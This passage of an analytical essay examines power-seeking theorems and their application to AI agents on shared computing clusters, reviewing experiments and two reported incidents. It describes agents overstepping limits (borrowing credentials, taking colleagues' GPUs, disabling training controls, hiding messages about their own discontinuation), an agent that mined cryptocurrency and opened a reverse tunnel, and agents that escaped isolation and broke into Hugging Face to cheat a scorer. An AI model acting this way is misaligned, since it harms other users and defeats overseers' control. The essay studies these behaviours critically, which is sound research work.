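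Turner agreed that the environment limits what any agent can do. It also determines what he called the alignment tax, the difference in success rate between the best plan overall and the best safe plan. If an agent could finish a migration with 95% reliability by borrowing a colleague's credentials and with 80% reliability without them, the tax would be 15 percentage points. Whether the agent accepts the lower success rate to stay safe depends on the agent. Turner accepted that if no safe plan could succeed at all, the danger would lie in attempting the task.

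A commenter on the essay thought this didn't answer the practical question. When someone closes a partition between two containers of gas, the gas won't end up nearly all on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles look like that. A device that opened and shut the partition at exactly the right moments could produce such an arrangement, but that possibility doesn't undermine the explanation. Dangerous plans may similarly outnumber safe ones by so much that most ways of building an AI system would lead to a dangerous plan. The commenter didn't claim to know whether this was true, but thought that refuting it would take more than showing that an agent that selects safe plans is possible.

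Turner is right that a count of plans can't produce a prediction by itself, but the commenter is right that a large enough count could outweigh most differences between agents. The comparison with gas looks weak for present coding agents, because developers train them on human work and then adjust which actions they prefer, so their plans are far from a random sample of everything that would succeed. Turner allowed that a weaker claim might hold, in which optimising hard for success produces agents that select dangerous plans, largely because so many dangerous plans exist. Researchers can test this claim about training by changing how strongly they reward success and watching which plans the agent chooses.

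## From open options to compute, credentials and other users

An agent can keep its options open without taking anything from anyone. A session that stays open overnight may use no GPUs, and giving one user read access rarely takes it away from another. The more specific worry about agents on shared machines is that they may gather computing power and credentials they don't need, and that other people may end up with less.

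### The resource conjecture

In one sentence of their discussion, Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their theorems and conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They add that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

Their model has only one decision-maker. Other people appear only in the probabilities of moving between states, so a colleague losing access to a machine is a change of state like any other. The model also has no separate category for resources. To derive the conjecture, someone would have to show that resources let the agent reach more outcomes, that they are worth the effort of getting them, and that other people lose resources when the agent gains them.

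The paper cites experiments on harm to others that use empowerment, a measure of how much a player's actions can affect what the player later observes. In a game between an agent and a human, an agent that minimises the human's empowerment behaves adversarially, and agents that maximise it behave helpfully. But these agents had the human's options as their objective, while the conjecture is about agents that pursue another objective and harm people in doing so.

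Thorstad objects that the theorems support a claim about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. In his reading, shutdown avoidance matters later in the argument, where it answers people who say we could switch off a system that was trying to take over but doesn't show that a system would try.

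Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. The first is to argue that keeping options open requires taking as many resources as possible, both to use them and to stop humans from using them to close options off. He replies that removing people might itself close off options, and that an agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is to argue that the theorems already show agents accumulating power. But power in the formal sense only means being well placed to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could want that in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

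Thorstad is right that the theorems don't supply the missing step. But his standard is very high for a shared cluster, where an agent that cancels a colleague's job to free a GPU does harm without permanently disempowering anyone. Predicting such harm requires only the weaker claim that agents will pursue resources to some extent and harm others somewhat in the process.

### Three GPUs and two users

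Suppose a cluster has three GPUs. An agent takes one, two or three of them and starts one of three programs on each. Each program runs forever. A lasting configuration specifies which program runs on which GPU, so k GPUs give 3^k configurations. Another user gets the remaining GPUs. The agent's reward and the other user's reward each depend only on their own GPUs, and the reward for each configuration is drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

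| GPUs the agent takes | Its lasting configurations | Its POWER | Long-run chance that this choice is optimal | The other user's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/13 | 9/10 |
| 2 | 9 | 9/10 | 3/13 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 27 | 27/28 | 9/13 | 1/2 |

In this model, the theorems do imply that taking more GPUs tends to be optimal. The 27 configurations of three GPUs contain three separate copies of the nine configurations of two. So in every orbit, taking three GPUs is optimal in the long run for at least three times as many reward functions as taking two.

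But the gain in POWER shrinks quickly with each GPU. The second adds 0.15, the third 0.064, and a fourth would add 0.024. The gain shrinks because POWER can't exceed the average value of the highest reward anywhere in the model (Proposition 5.4 in Turner and colleagues' paper), and that average is below 1 here. An agent with three GPUs therefore has less than 0.04 left to gain, however large the cluster is.

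A small gain may not be worth a wait, and the probability that an option is optimal doesn't show how long a wait is worthwhile. Suppose the agent must choose how many GPUs to request before it learns which configuration it will want, and it earns nothing while it waits. At γ = 0.99, it should accept a delay of up to 18 steps to get two GPUs instead of one, but only six more steps for a third and two more for a fourth.

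The other user's losses don't shrink in the same way. When the agent takes the third GPU, it gains 0.064 and the other user loses 0.25. So POWER-seeking harms someone else in this example, but only because the cluster has no spare GPUs. If three more were idle, the other user would lose nothing.

Power isn't always scarce. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody has it at another's expense. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer, but he leaves the exact conditions as an open problem. Power on a cluster can be rivalrous or not, depending on the resource, since two users can read the same dataset, but if one fills a GPU, there is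 no room on it for the other.

The value of extra GPUs also depends on the reward. If the agent has one job that needs one GPU, and the reward depends only on whether the job finishes, all three allocations are equally good, and the agent wastes any time it spends getting the two extra GPUs.

The result changes if the agent wants as much total output as possible. Suppose each program has a value between 0 and 1, drawn independently and uniformly, and the reward adds up the values of the programs running. The agent then runs its best program on every GPU, which is worth 0.75 on average with one GPU, 1.5 with two and 2.25 with three. The gain from each extra GPU no longer shrinks, and taking all three is optimal whenever at least one program has a value above zero. The agent seeks more GPUs here because its goal adds up output, and a count of configurations doesn't establish that an agent has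 such a goal.

Finally, holding GPUs adds little to an agent's POWER if it can get them back whenever it wants. If it can release a GPU and reclaim it in one step, the limit for reversible steps means that holding the GPU changes POWER by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. On a busy cluster, a released GPU goes to the next person in the queue, so the agent has a reason to keep it, and keeping it makes other users wait longer.

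### When taking from others is optimal

The formal result closest to the conjecture predates Turner and colleagues' work. It comes from Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose model includes resources from the start. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) restates it in detail.

At each step the agent chooses an action in every region of the universe and decides how many resources to spend there. Each region's next state depends only on its present state and on the agent's action in it. Resources spent in a region may produce new ones, and the agent saves whatever it doesn't spend. The process ends after a fixed number of steps. The agent's total utility is the sum of separate utilities for the regions.

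A plan for a region is a "cheap lunch" if it always returns the resources invested in it and sometimes yields more. Suppose a colleague's cache takes up 50 GB on a shared disk. Clearing it requires 1 GB of temporary space, which the agent gets back at the end, so this is a cheap lunch. Three theorems then apply:

1. If the agent is indifferent to the colleague's directory, and clearing the cache is compatible with some optimal plan, then adding it to that plan leaves the plan optimal.
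2. Take the best plans that gain nothing from the directory. If adding the cheap lunch to one of them would raise the agent's utility elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the directory in some way.
3. The same holds if the agent does care about the directory, provided that its possible states differ in value to the agent by at most c in total and the gain elsewhere exceeds c.

If the extra space is worth 5 to the agent's own project and c is 3, every optimal plan takes something from the colleague. If c is 10, the third theorem doesn't apply, and the agent's choice depends on how much weight it gives to losing this particular cache.

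The argument doesn't rely on orbits or random goals. According to *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, an agent will take an action that increases its resources unless it has a specific incentive not to. Clusters are full of such incentives, and the model leaves many of them out. In the model, unspent resources always carry over to the next step, so no administrator can confiscate them. Each region also changes only through the agent's action there, so clearing the cache can't lead anyone to suspend the account that runs the agent's own project.

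Adding that risk can reverse the result. If there is a 30% chance of a suspension that would set the agent's project back by 20, the expected loss is 6, which outweighs the gain of 5. The theorem is still correct, but clearing the cache now leaves the agent worse off on average.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that anyone who expects a superintelligent machine with no preferences about humans to leave humans alone must argue that acquiring their resources isn't worth what it would take. That is often easy to argue on a cluster, since submitting a job to the queue is usually easier than breaking into another user's job. It is harder to argue when the queue is a week long and a colleague's files are world-writable.

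Their illustration is a universe made of bits, divided into regions. The agent can burn an unspent bit in any region to gain one unit of energy, and use one unit to restore a spent bit elsewhere. It gives each region a weight and tries to maximize the weighted total of unspent bits. If a colleague's region has weight 1 and the agent's own has weight 2, burning a bit in the colleague's region and restoring one in its own raises the total by 1. The agent therefore keeps doing this until it runs out of bits to burn or restore.

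Thorstad replies that designers choose the weights. If they give the human region the highest weight, the same theorems imply that the agent will move resources towards people. He adds that an agent with no concern for humanity would unsurprisingly treat it badly, and compares this to how he grinds coffee beans, which he cares little about. He also sees a second change of subject, because the theorems concern trade-offs between regions, which moral philosophers have long studied, rather than goals that very different agents would share.

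His point about the weights is stronger for humanity as a whole than for a file server. A designer can easily tell an agent to value people, but listing every cache, job and configuration file that some colleague depends on is much harder, and an agent treats anything it gives no weight as free to use. An access rule removes the action, so nobody has to find the right weight.

### More choices without more resources

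In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks which actions a rational agent would choose if we knew nothing about its desires. He models this ignorance by drawing the desires at random. Each way the world might turn out gets its own independent value, with the same average for all of them and an even chance of falling above or below it.

When an agent with random desires makes a single choice between any two actions, each is equally likely to be better. If it has to keep or delete a key and will never make another decision, we have no reason to expect one over the other.

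When an agent has three or more actions and the values of outcomes follow a normal distribution, it is biased towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose deleting the key has one certain result, keeping it has two equally likely results, and copying it to another machine has four. The agent then deletes the key 38% of the time, keeps it 33% of the time and copies it 29% of the time. An average over many outcomes is rarely extreme, so it is less often the highest of the three. Gaining resources could well make the future less predictable, in which case this bias would make the agent less likely to gain them.

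Gallow finds a second bias, towards preserving the agent's present desires, and a third, towards actions that allow more choices later. In his example of the third, an agent is offered a prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes and random desires, the first is the best only one time in ten, so the agent usually waits. Turner and colleagues proved much the same tendency in a different model.

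But Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards power or survival. In his example, an agent can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to many more possible choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play, although each round has a one-in-six chance of killing it. An agent can therefore tend to favour options that might lead to more choices without tending to make sure it gets those choices.

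An agent can have more choices with other people around than without them. Gallow points out that other agents tend to force us to make decisions, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. On a cluster, each colleague who submits a job, reports a bug or changes a shared file gives the agent something new to respond to. If the agent locked everyone out, it would control more of the cluster but might have fewer decisions to make.

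Like Thorstad, Gallow points out that a useful means may not be worth pursuing. He isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about its desires. His answer is fair for drawbacks such as dishonesty or rule-breaking, but it is less convincing for the number of steps a task takes, because a more capable agent can reduce that number whatever it wants.

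### Which permissions give more power

Tarsney proves that no ranking of permissions by how much power they give can work for every pair of choices. An auditor therefore can't simply rank permissions this way and watch the ones at the top.

He treats an agent's power as the range of lotteries over final outcomes that it can bring about. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of values and makes complete indifference infinitely unlikely. Some comparisons are then clear:

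- If one position offers every lottery that another does, and some more, the agent is more likely to choose it than the other.
- If it extends the other's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.
- If it extends a relabelled copy of the other's range in every direction, the agent is again more likely to choose it, but not certain to.

Tarsney suggests that computing power, like money and energy, might add to an agent's options without removing any. He warns that this is quite idealised. Most real choices give up some option that another choice would have kept, so the options left by one choice rarely include all those left by the other. For instance, an agent that gets more GPUs may have to send an administrator a monthly report, and it then loses the option of working without reporting.

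His impossibility proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose one of four versions of a program will be released. A veto lets the agent rule out one version, which leaves each of the others with a 1/3 chance of release. A priority vote lets it raise one version's chance to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6.

| What the agent wants | Its chance of a good result with a veto | With a priority vote |
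|---|---|---|
| Any version except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| One particular version | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent prefers the veto if it is easy to please and the vote if it is hard to please. We could be almost sure that it is one kind or the other and still have no reason to think it likes any version more than the rest. So any ranking that compares every pair of positions will sometimes fail to predict which of the two an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

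An auditor comparing a key that can block deployments with one that can speed them up needs to know something about the agent's goals, such as whether one bad release would ruin the result or a single good release would achieve it.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it can gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other option gives an expected-utility maximiser higher expected utility, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly.

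The agent may still decline to seek absolute power if the attempt is risky and its prospects are already good. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. An agent that expects a value of 0.2 if it doesn't try should accept any risk of failure below 80%, while one that expects 0.9 should accept only a risk below 10%. Tarsney thinks we may learn little from convergence about agents in a world like the present one, where even the strongest agents can't hope to come close to absolute power and seeking it is dangerous.

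An agent with root access in an isolated container can put the files into almost any state. If its goal concerns only those files, it already has nearly absolute power over everything relevant to that goal, and Tarsney's argument gives it no reason to seek more. If its goal concerns a whole company's network, an account that administers every machine could bring it close to absolute power. Tarsney's result is most useful for predicting how agents will treat such accounts, and least useful for predicting how they will treat one more GPU on a cluster with hundreds of users.

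### A key, a quota and a copied file

Arguments for a concrete prediction usually mix theorems, the conjecture and intuition. The table separates these for three things an agent might do after finishing a task.

| Prediction | What a theorem supports | What the resource conjecture adds | What rests on intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps a key it no longer needs | Keeping the key is at least as good for every goal about final outcomes, if holding it is free and the agent can delete it later | Farsighted agents tend to collect keys at other people's expense | The agent expects to want the key again |
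| It requests a larger quota | Having more GPUs is optimal for most reward functions, if every configuration has its own reward and requests cost nothing | It tends to take GPUs that others need | Its goal keeps improving with more compute |
| It copies files to another host | Copying is at least as good for every goal about final outcomes, if it is free, unnoticed and reversible | It tends to fill machines that others need | It regards the copy as protection against shutdown |

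Holding a key is rarely risk-free, because someone might steal it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the database will need a repair that only the agent can make, using the key, and a 3% chance that an intruder will steal the key from the agent and damage the database. An agent that wants the database intact should delete the key. A theorem that assumes holding the key carries no risk gives the wrong answer for this agent, even though the agent's goal is ordinary.

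An auditor can also mistake a leftover key for a sign of power-seeking. Deleting a key takes an action, so an indifferent agent will probably leave it. Many engineers leave old keys behind for the same reason. It would be better evidence if the agent acted to keep the key, for example by moving it before a scheduled clean-up.

A request for more quota is easier to observe and less harmful, since an administrator can refuse it and unused quota takes no GPUs from anyone. But the reason for the request is hard to identify. An agent with a limit of two GPUs and a job that needs four will ask for more because of the job. Instrumental convergence predicts more broadly that agents with many different goals will ask, including those whose jobs fit on one GPU. The cluster model supports this broader prediction only when every configuration has its own reward or the goal adds up output.

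Copying a file to another host gives an agent new choices only if it can act on that host. An archive on a machine the agent can't log in to is closer to an ordinary backup.

Suppose the agent could act there, but the transfer is forbidden and has a one-in-six chance of ending the session for good, as in Gallow's roulette. If the transfer succeeds, the agent can choose among nine new outcomes. All outcomes, including the closed session, have independent uniform rewards, and only the long run matters. An agent with just one outcome available where it is will take the risk 83% of the time. An agent that already has nine outcomes, and would keep them if the transfer succeeded, takes it only 29% of the time.

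The host, the file and the danger are the same in both cases, but the prediction changes because the agent in the second case already has most of what extra options could give it. If its reward depends only on a task it has already finished, and nothing can undo the result, it has no reason to copy the file.

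## What measurements on language-model agents show

An experiment can test whether a real agent behaves like the agents in the theorems, though it can't refute the theorems, which are proven. The experimenter needs to give the agent many different goals in a fixed environment and count how often it picks the action that keeps more options open.

Suppose a coding agent works in a container that holds an administrator key, which a scheduled clean-up will soon delete. The agent could move the key somewhere safe, but none of its tasks require that. A tester gives it 100 unrelated tasks in identical containers and counts how often it moves the key, then repeats the runs with a key that has visibly expired. If the agent moves working keys much more often than expired ones, it is responding to what the key can do. If it moves both equally often, it may have a habit of copying files.

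To match the theorems, the tester would have to include the swapped version of each task, even if no one would ask for it. A sample of real users' requests would instead show how often the behaviour will occur in practice.

### Estimating options from transcripts

The tester also has to know which actions keep options open. Harris could compute POWER for agents in mazes because a maze has few enough squares to solve for many reward functions, but a repository has far too many possible states for that.

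Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, work from transcripts instead. They estimate empowerment, which measures how much better one can predict a future state after learning which action the agent took. For an agent in state s that takes action a and is later in state s*, it is the average of

log [P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s)],

where the discount rate determines how far ahead s* tends to lie. The classical definition takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions. Song and colleagues use the choices the agent really makes, and call the result effective empowerment.

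In the ten-state model with γ close to 1, an agent in W that produces each of the four versions equally often has an effective empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An agent in R that leaves each of the two reports equally often scores 1 bit, and an agent in E scores 0. POWER ranks the three states in the same order. But effective empowerment, unlike POWER, depends on what a particular agent does in a state. An agent that always produces W1 scores 0 in W because its action is fully predictable, while POWER at W is still 4/5. Song and colleagues collect transcripts from many tasks, which helps keep the agent's choices varied.

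Counting transitions works badly on text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" look like different states. Their method, EELMA, gets around this in three steps:

1. A language model turns each observation and action into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. A network learns to pick out the observation that really came later from a batch that includes observations from other transcripts. It learns to do this both with and without knowing the agent's action.
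3. The difference between the two scores, averaged over the transcripts, is the estimate. If knowing the action doesn't help the network, the action made little difference.

EELMA therefore learns a state encoding from data, where the theorems need someone to supply one.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on two games small enough to calculate the true values, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. When they reworded the observations at random, the typical error in the grid was 0.05 bits for EELMA and 0.30 for direct counting. The results reported for the reworded Tower of Hanoi seem inconsistent. The main text gives a typical error of 0.13 bits, but an appendix puts the average estimate at 0.025 bits when the true average is 0.295.

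#### Browsing and customer service

Song and colleagues then applied EELMA to WebArena, a set of browsing tasks on simulated websites, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B as the agents. In three of the four domains, models with higher empowerment earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth domain, online shopping, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39.

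Qwen had a high empowerment score on the Reddit tasks but did badly at them. In 40% of its attempts it left the simulated site for outside pages such as the real Reddit, and this variety raised its score. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with tools, empowerment and reward both rose with model size on the airline tasks, with empowerment going from 0.59 to 0.74 bits. On the retail tasks, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smallest models had the highest empowerment because they invented invalid tool calls that each produced a different error message.

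In the test most relevant to credentials, an agent using a modified WebArena shop had to find a user name and password on a hidden page before it could do its tasks. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. The estimate can be negative, although true empowerment can't. Most of the evidence for this gap comes from passwords, since the difference for user names wasn't statistically significant.

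So EELMA can identify an action that opens up much of an environment without anyone labelling that action in advance. It can't show that the agent wanted the extra options, because every task in this experiment required logging in. Song and colleagues present empowerment as a measure of capability and say that a high score doesn't necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking.

They also cite a theorem that links empowerment to average reward, but its assumptions resemble those of the power-seeking theorems. It assumes rewards are drawn in a way that treats all states alike. One step of the proof also assumes that the agent's current actions don't affect the distant future, which is false wherever an agent can permanently lose access.

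EELMA could still help with the administrator-key test by showing whether moving the key affects what the agent can do later. The tester would then have to check whether agents move the key when their tasks don't require it.

### Shortcuts in a terminal

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to such a test. It uses seven terminal tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that normally breaks a rule. In one, an agent has to submit a GPU job before a deadline and can use a more privileged account that isn't assigned to it. In others, it can take cloud credits from another team, disable the controls that are about to end a training run, or leave hidden notes for its own future sessions.

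Each task has eight variants, which differ from the baseline in things such as whether anyone is watching, how much is at stake, whether the rules allow the shortcut and whether the official procedure works. One variant is a control like the expired key, because it allows the shortcut but makes it useless. A program checks the system's final state to see whether the agent took the shortcut, so the count doesn't depend on how the agent explains itself.

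Each of ten models attempted every variant of seven tasks three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and three of the tasks accounted for 73.

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or 33 more cases in 210 runs. The other seven variants together had at most 53 cases in 1,470 runs (3.6%). Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

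These results show that some models will break a rule when they can't finish a task any other way. That is instrumental behaviour, but it isn't instrumental convergence, which would mean agents with many different goals take the same step. Each environment here has only one goal, and that goal requires the shortcut when the official procedure is blocked.

The low rate in the other variants isn't evidence against the theorems either. When the official procedure works, an agent can finish the task by either route, so one whose only goal is to finish may have no reason to prefer the shortcut. Developers also train models to follow instructions, which could keep the rate low even where a shortcut would help. One could test the theorems in these environments by varying the task so that the privileged account or the extra credits were sometimes useful but never necessary.

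### Whether the consequences matter

An agent that breaks a rule to get some result should do so less often when it can't get that result. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Propensity Inference*. Whether the agent could get the result was one of 12 features they varied independently in 11 simulated workplaces. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can hide a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a security analyst can fail to report that an AI system has copied itself elsewhere.

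Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 628,653 responses from 23 models and estimated how much each of 12 features changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. They call six of the features strategic, because instrumental reasoning suggests they should matter. These include a threat to the AI, a conflict between its goals and people's, human review of its actions, and whether the forbidden action would work. The other six include the date, irrelevant filler text and general instructions about how to behave.

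The two groups of features had about equal predictive power. For most models, the strategic features accounted for between 30% and 70% of what the 12 features could explain together, and this share showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Giving the AI an explicit goal, or a goal that conflicted with people's, had some of the largest effects. In 92% of the cases where either of these two features had a clear effect, the effect was an increase.

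Whether the action would work had little effect on what the models did. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models respond more to salient parts of the story than to consequences. That would make the theorems harder to apply, because they concern agents that choose by outcomes. The evidence is limited because a threat often took up several paragraphs, while the clues about whether the action would work were subtler. Nobody checked systematically whether the models had understood those clues.

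A large effect of conflicting goals can also have an innocent cause. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of GPUs. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often didn't when there was one. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which still counted as unsanctioned because the email wasn't sent.

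The scenarios aren't typical of ordinary work. The first versions usually produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. This can create false effects. If researchers adjust a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, removing the threat will probably lower the rate of misbehaviour even if the threat had nothing to do with it. They reduced this risk by testing their revisions on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. That makes comparisons between features more trustworthy, but not the absolute rates.

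The environments are controlled well enough for the key test, but the goals vary too little. Many of the actions counted as unsanctioned, such as leaving an email unsent, also don't give the AI more options for pursuing other goals.

### Prompts and training stages

Two other studies use InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios on avoiding shutdown, breaking into systems, self-copying, deception and similar behaviour. A second language model judges whether each answer proposes or endorses such behaviour. The scenarios measure what a model writes about a situation, and the model cannot actually carry out most of the options they describe.

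Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short instructions to the end of each prompt. He told the model either to put finishing its objective first and preserve its ability to act, or to be transparent, accept being overridden, and not to deceive, resist shutdown or copy itself. He tested both instructions on six versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, in two sizes (4 and 30 billion parameters). The base versions were not trained to follow instructions, the instruct versions were, and the thinking versions were trained to reason at greater length.

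| Model | Instrumental answers when told to preserve its ability to act | When told to accept being overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 66% | 24% |
| 4B instruct | 72% | 4% |
| 4B thinking | 82% | 10% |
| 30B base | 60% | 25% |
| 30B instruct | 82% | 3% |
| 30B thinking | 73% | 4% |

The base versions changed the least at both sizes, so much of the effect seems to come from training models to follow instructions. But an instruction to preserve one's ability to act comes close to asking for the behaviour, whereas the theorems concern agents that keep their options open because of their goals, without being told to. Every run also had an added ending, so the table doesn't show what the models do by default. It does show that a count on this benchmark can depend more on one sentence of the prompt than on the scenario.

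Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, asked whether reinforcement learning makes such answers more common. It might, because it pushes a model towards higher reward, and the best policies for most reward functions keep options open. They tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a maths answer is correct.

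The rate of instrumental answers was 25.0% after imitation, 38.2% after the preference stage, 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning and 11.8% at the end. Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began. The rise from 38.2% to 46.1% is within the margin of error, since each answer counts for 1.3 percentage points and the 95% intervals for the two stages overlap widely. The later fall is clearer. Between the imitation stage and the end of training, the model stopped giving an instrumental answer in 13 scenarios and started giving one in three. In a preliminary comparison, the rate for the 32-billion-parameter version also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

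Alparslan and colleagues' scores depend on which model judges the answers. When they had a second model score the same answers, it agreed with the first on 69% of them on average and on only 55% at step 200. They also cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens. If the model learned to reason at greater length during training, more of its later answers may have been cut off before they reached a plan, which would lower the rate even if its plans had not changed.

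Even a clean result would be weak evidence about the theorems. A reward for correct maths answers gives a model no reason to avoid shutdown in an unrelated story, so optimal behaviour under that reward implies neither a rise nor a fall in shutdown avoidance. A better test would be to train copies of one agent on many different rewards in an environment where extra access is really available, and compare how often the copies take it.

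### Agents that took compute or access

Experiments can measure how often a behavior occurs, but usually in artificial settings. Incidents happen in real settings, but nobody chose the agents' goals as a test, and cases where nothing happened go unnoticed.

#### Mining and a tunnel

*Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on its ROME coding agent, describes one such incident. The company's cloud firewall detected training servers trying to reach internal network resources and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but when they compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, they found that the traffic occurred while the agent was running code. The agent had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and at least once it had opened a reverse tunnel, a connection from inside the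 network that lets an outside machine in.

No prompt included instructions for mining or tunnelling, and the tasks didn't require either. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) made the case widely known, with a headline that suggests the agent sought freedom. The technical report describes the actions as "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but doesn't identify any goal they served. Its account of the incident quotes none of the agent's reasoning and doesn't give the number of episodes.

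Several explanations fit what the team saw.

- *Reward hacking.* Probing the network could have begun as a search for answers or missing software. Mining is harder to explain this way, because it wouldn't help a program pass its tests.
- *Imitation.* The training data included about a million GitHub repositories and terminal sessions from developer forums. Administrators often use reverse tunnels, and mining scripts are common in public code, so the agent may have reproduced something familiar.
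- *Accidental reinforcement.* ROME learned through a variant of REINFORCE, so if an episode included mining and also passed its tests, training could have strengthened both.
- *Confusion.* The agent may have misjudged what its task was or which machines it was supposed to use.
- *Option-keeping.* Money and outside access are useful for many goals, as long as the agent can later spend the money or use the connection.

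The incident doesn't show which explanation is right, though imitation with some accidental reinforcement requires the fewest assumptions about the agent. The option-keeping explanation would be more convincing if the agent had used the money or the tunnel for something else, or if it had mined under many different tasks and stopped when mining could earn nothing.

#### The Hugging Face intrusion

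There is much more evidence about why agents acted as they did in a July 2026 incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in internal cybersecurity tests got around their isolation, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared a message board, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion.

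The investigators had AI systems label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

- 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work, or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts from private datasets.
- 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.
- 21 wanted to help the other agents.

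METR's team didn't have time to check these labels in detail, but OpenAI's account matches them on the main point. OpenAI lists cheating on the tests as a primary cause, along with the agents' persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

Confusion about the scoring also played a large part. Many agents already had the answer they needed to submit, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the additional access couldn't have improved their scores. An analyst who knew how the scorer worked and assumed the agents were optimal would have predicted that they would submit the answer and stop.

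Of the agents in both incidents, the 66 with a broader interest in infrastructure came closest to keeping their options open. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Following Omohundro and Bostrom, one would expect this of an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need. But the agents were also passing goals to one another. In METR's sample, 25 had joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or as part of a division of labour.

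Self-preservation fits the observed behaviour less well. METR describes some agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, or ended their runs early so that others could learn from the result. Bostrom had allowed for this, noting that software with many copies need not put much value on any one of them. The theorems could also fit this behaviour if the whole group were treated as the agent, but an analyst who modelled each agent separately would have predicted the opposite.

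Some agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure on these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. That software may have removed some options as well as changing the agents' behaviour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

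Hundreds of agents with different assignments ended up seeking the same access, which is some evidence of instrumental convergence. The evidence is limited because every assignment was to break into a piece of software and satisfy the same scorer, and most of the agents were stuck for the same reason. It would be stronger if agents in the same environment had also collected credentials while doing tasks they could finish honestly, such as writing documentation or fixing a spreadsheet.
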